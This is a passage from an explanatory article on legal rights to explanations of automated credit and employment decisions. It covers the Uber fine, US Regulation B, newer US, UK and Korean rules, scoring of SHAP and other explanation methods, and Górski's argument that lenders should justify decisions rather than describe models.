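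Workers' organisations worry about these changes, because employees often request their data to gather evidence for a dispute. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a page of reports from the German news site netzpolitik.org, summarises a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. According to the site, Uber drivers, for example, have used such requests to defend their rights at work.

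### The €825 million fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the software could permanently close their account.

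According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French authority, these counted as automated decisions under Article 22 because nobody at Uber had taken part in them and a driver with a blocked account could not earn anything through the platform. The fine therefore punished Uber for automating the decisions and for not telling drivers enough about it. Since it did not punish Uber for explaining a particular decision badly, it does not test the standard the CJEU set in CK's case.

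Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. If the fine is upheld, it will be the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

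### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its credit law is older than the GDPR and in some ways stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, lenders that refuse applicants must give them the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary says that lenders must disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, and advises against giving more than four.

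These rules would have helped the 55-year-old applicant whose age counted against him. An American bank would have to disclose his age as a principal reason, not just advise him to cancel some credit cards, and the disclosure might expose it to a discrimination claim.

The commentary gives lenders some choice in how they identify the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just qualified. The points table in the earlier loan example shows how much this choice can matter for the applicant with all three drawbacks.

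| | Applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Average for people who just qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Short time in job | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The averages for all applicants assume the same mix of people as in the earlier SHAP example. The people who just qualified have 35 points, below the limit of 40, because they have missed a payment and are new to their jobs but have good incomes. Compared with all applicants, the refused man's main problem is his missed payment, which puts him 20 points above the average. Compared with people who just qualified, his only problem is his income. Both notices would be true, but he would try to fix different things depending on which one he received.

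Lenders also do not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. He may learn that his income was too low but not what income would have been enough, which a counterfactual explanation would include.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. It said that lenders may not use a model if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations are only approximations, and that lenders must be able to check them against the model. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a standard form if it was not the real reason.

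The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B did not change, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. But applicants can no longer rely on official guidance that using a complex model does not excuse a lender from this duty, and would have to persuade a court of that themselves.

### Newer rules in the United States, Britain and South Korea

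Two American states will extend duties of this kind beyond credit from January 2027. Colorado's SB 26-189 replaces an AI law the state passed in 2024. The new law requires companies that use automated systems in important decisions, such as ones about jobs or housing, to tell people what part the system played in a decision that went against them.

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions. People will be able to ask a business about the system's logic and how the system led to the outcome in their case, although the business may withhold trade secrets. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal law, so a Californian who is refused a loan will still depend mainly on Regulation B.

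The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its rules. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the general ban on significant automated decisions, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still give people information about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not expressly require this information to include the reasons in the individual case. British courts may take the CJEU's ruling on CK into account but do not have to follow it.

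South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result. It treats loan screening as a high-impact use, so companies need a plan for explaining the results. Explanations are required only as far as is technically and reasonably possible, a limit similar to the OECD's "where feasible". A Korean lender may therefore be able to cite complexity as a reason not to explain a result, which an Austrian lender cannot do. South Korea's data protection law also lets people request an explanation of a fully automated decision.

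### Would SHAP satisfy the AI Act?

None of these laws names a method. In April 2026 Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods against the explanation duties in the AI Act. For Article 86, they judged that an explanation should include only features that influenced the output (P) and leave out only those that did not (N). It should also be stable when the input changes slightly (S), hard to manipulate (A) and brief (B). They marked each method from 1 to 5 on each property, and dividing by 5 gives values for this formula:

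Score = ⅓ × [ (P + N) / 2 + (S + ½A) / 1.5 + B ]

The three terms measure faithfulness, robustness to manipulation and brevity. Robustness has half weight because the researchers read the article as only partly requiring it. For example, counterfactuals from a program called DiCE score ⅓ × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8), or 0.67.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
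| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The scores are also less precise than they look. ChatGPT produced the first set of marks, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. The rankings held when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks.

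SHAP's lead depends on its perfect marks for faithfulness, which seem too generous. In the earlier example of three lenders, income had a SHAP share of zero in Lender C's model even though a higher income would have halved the applicant's risk. The second property is meant to rule out this kind of omission. If SHAP got 3 instead of 5 for both faithfulness properties, its total would fall to 0.67, just below that of anchors.

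The study covers only methods for explaining black-box models. It leaves out points tables, which may be the simplest way to comply because a lender can show an applicant exactly how it reached his score. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure. The lender has to explain separately whether the loan officer considered anything else or could overrule the score, because neither a points table nor a SHAP chart can show this.

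### A description of the model or a justification of the decision?

Górski argues that the law should require lenders to justify their decisions instead of describing their models. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or mood, but she has to show how the facts and the law lead to the result. She doesn't have to provide a record of her brain activity. In Górski's view, SHAP and similar methods give borrowers the equivalent of that record, which describes how the model reached its output but doesn't justify the decision.

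Górski compares a credit score to an expert's report in court. Polish judges usually follow such reports, but they may not justify a judgment just by saying that an expert decided the matter. He argues that a bank relying on a score should likewise have to say why the score warrants a refusal under its rules and the contract. He finds support in the wording of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. He also cites studies in which lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were unsure how to interpret it.

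Górski is right that a list of weights is of little use to most borrowers, and the CJEU's rejection of bare formulas supports this view. A justification also lets the borrower dispute the bank's reasoning. If the bank says a missed payment shows he is unreliable, he can reply that he was in hospital at the time.

The best reply is that a justification can be sound and still conceal the real reason. A bank could send the 55-year-old a well-reasoned, accurate letter about his credit cards even though his age had decided the matter. Judges' reasons can hide their motives too, but judges tend to live up to the reasons they give, while reasons that someone else writes for a model don't change how it decides. Górski suggests that language models could draft these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Unless the drafts were also checked against the scoring model, this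 would make convincing letters easier to produce but no more likely to give the real reason.

The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" suggests that EU law already rules out such a letter. A lender could meet both demands by writing its reasons in ordinary language and citing only grounds that testing shows influenced the model. It would keep the technical evidence for the regulator or court that checks the letter. Regulation B already requires something similar of American lenders, who must state their reasons in words an applicant can read and draw them from the factors they actually scored.
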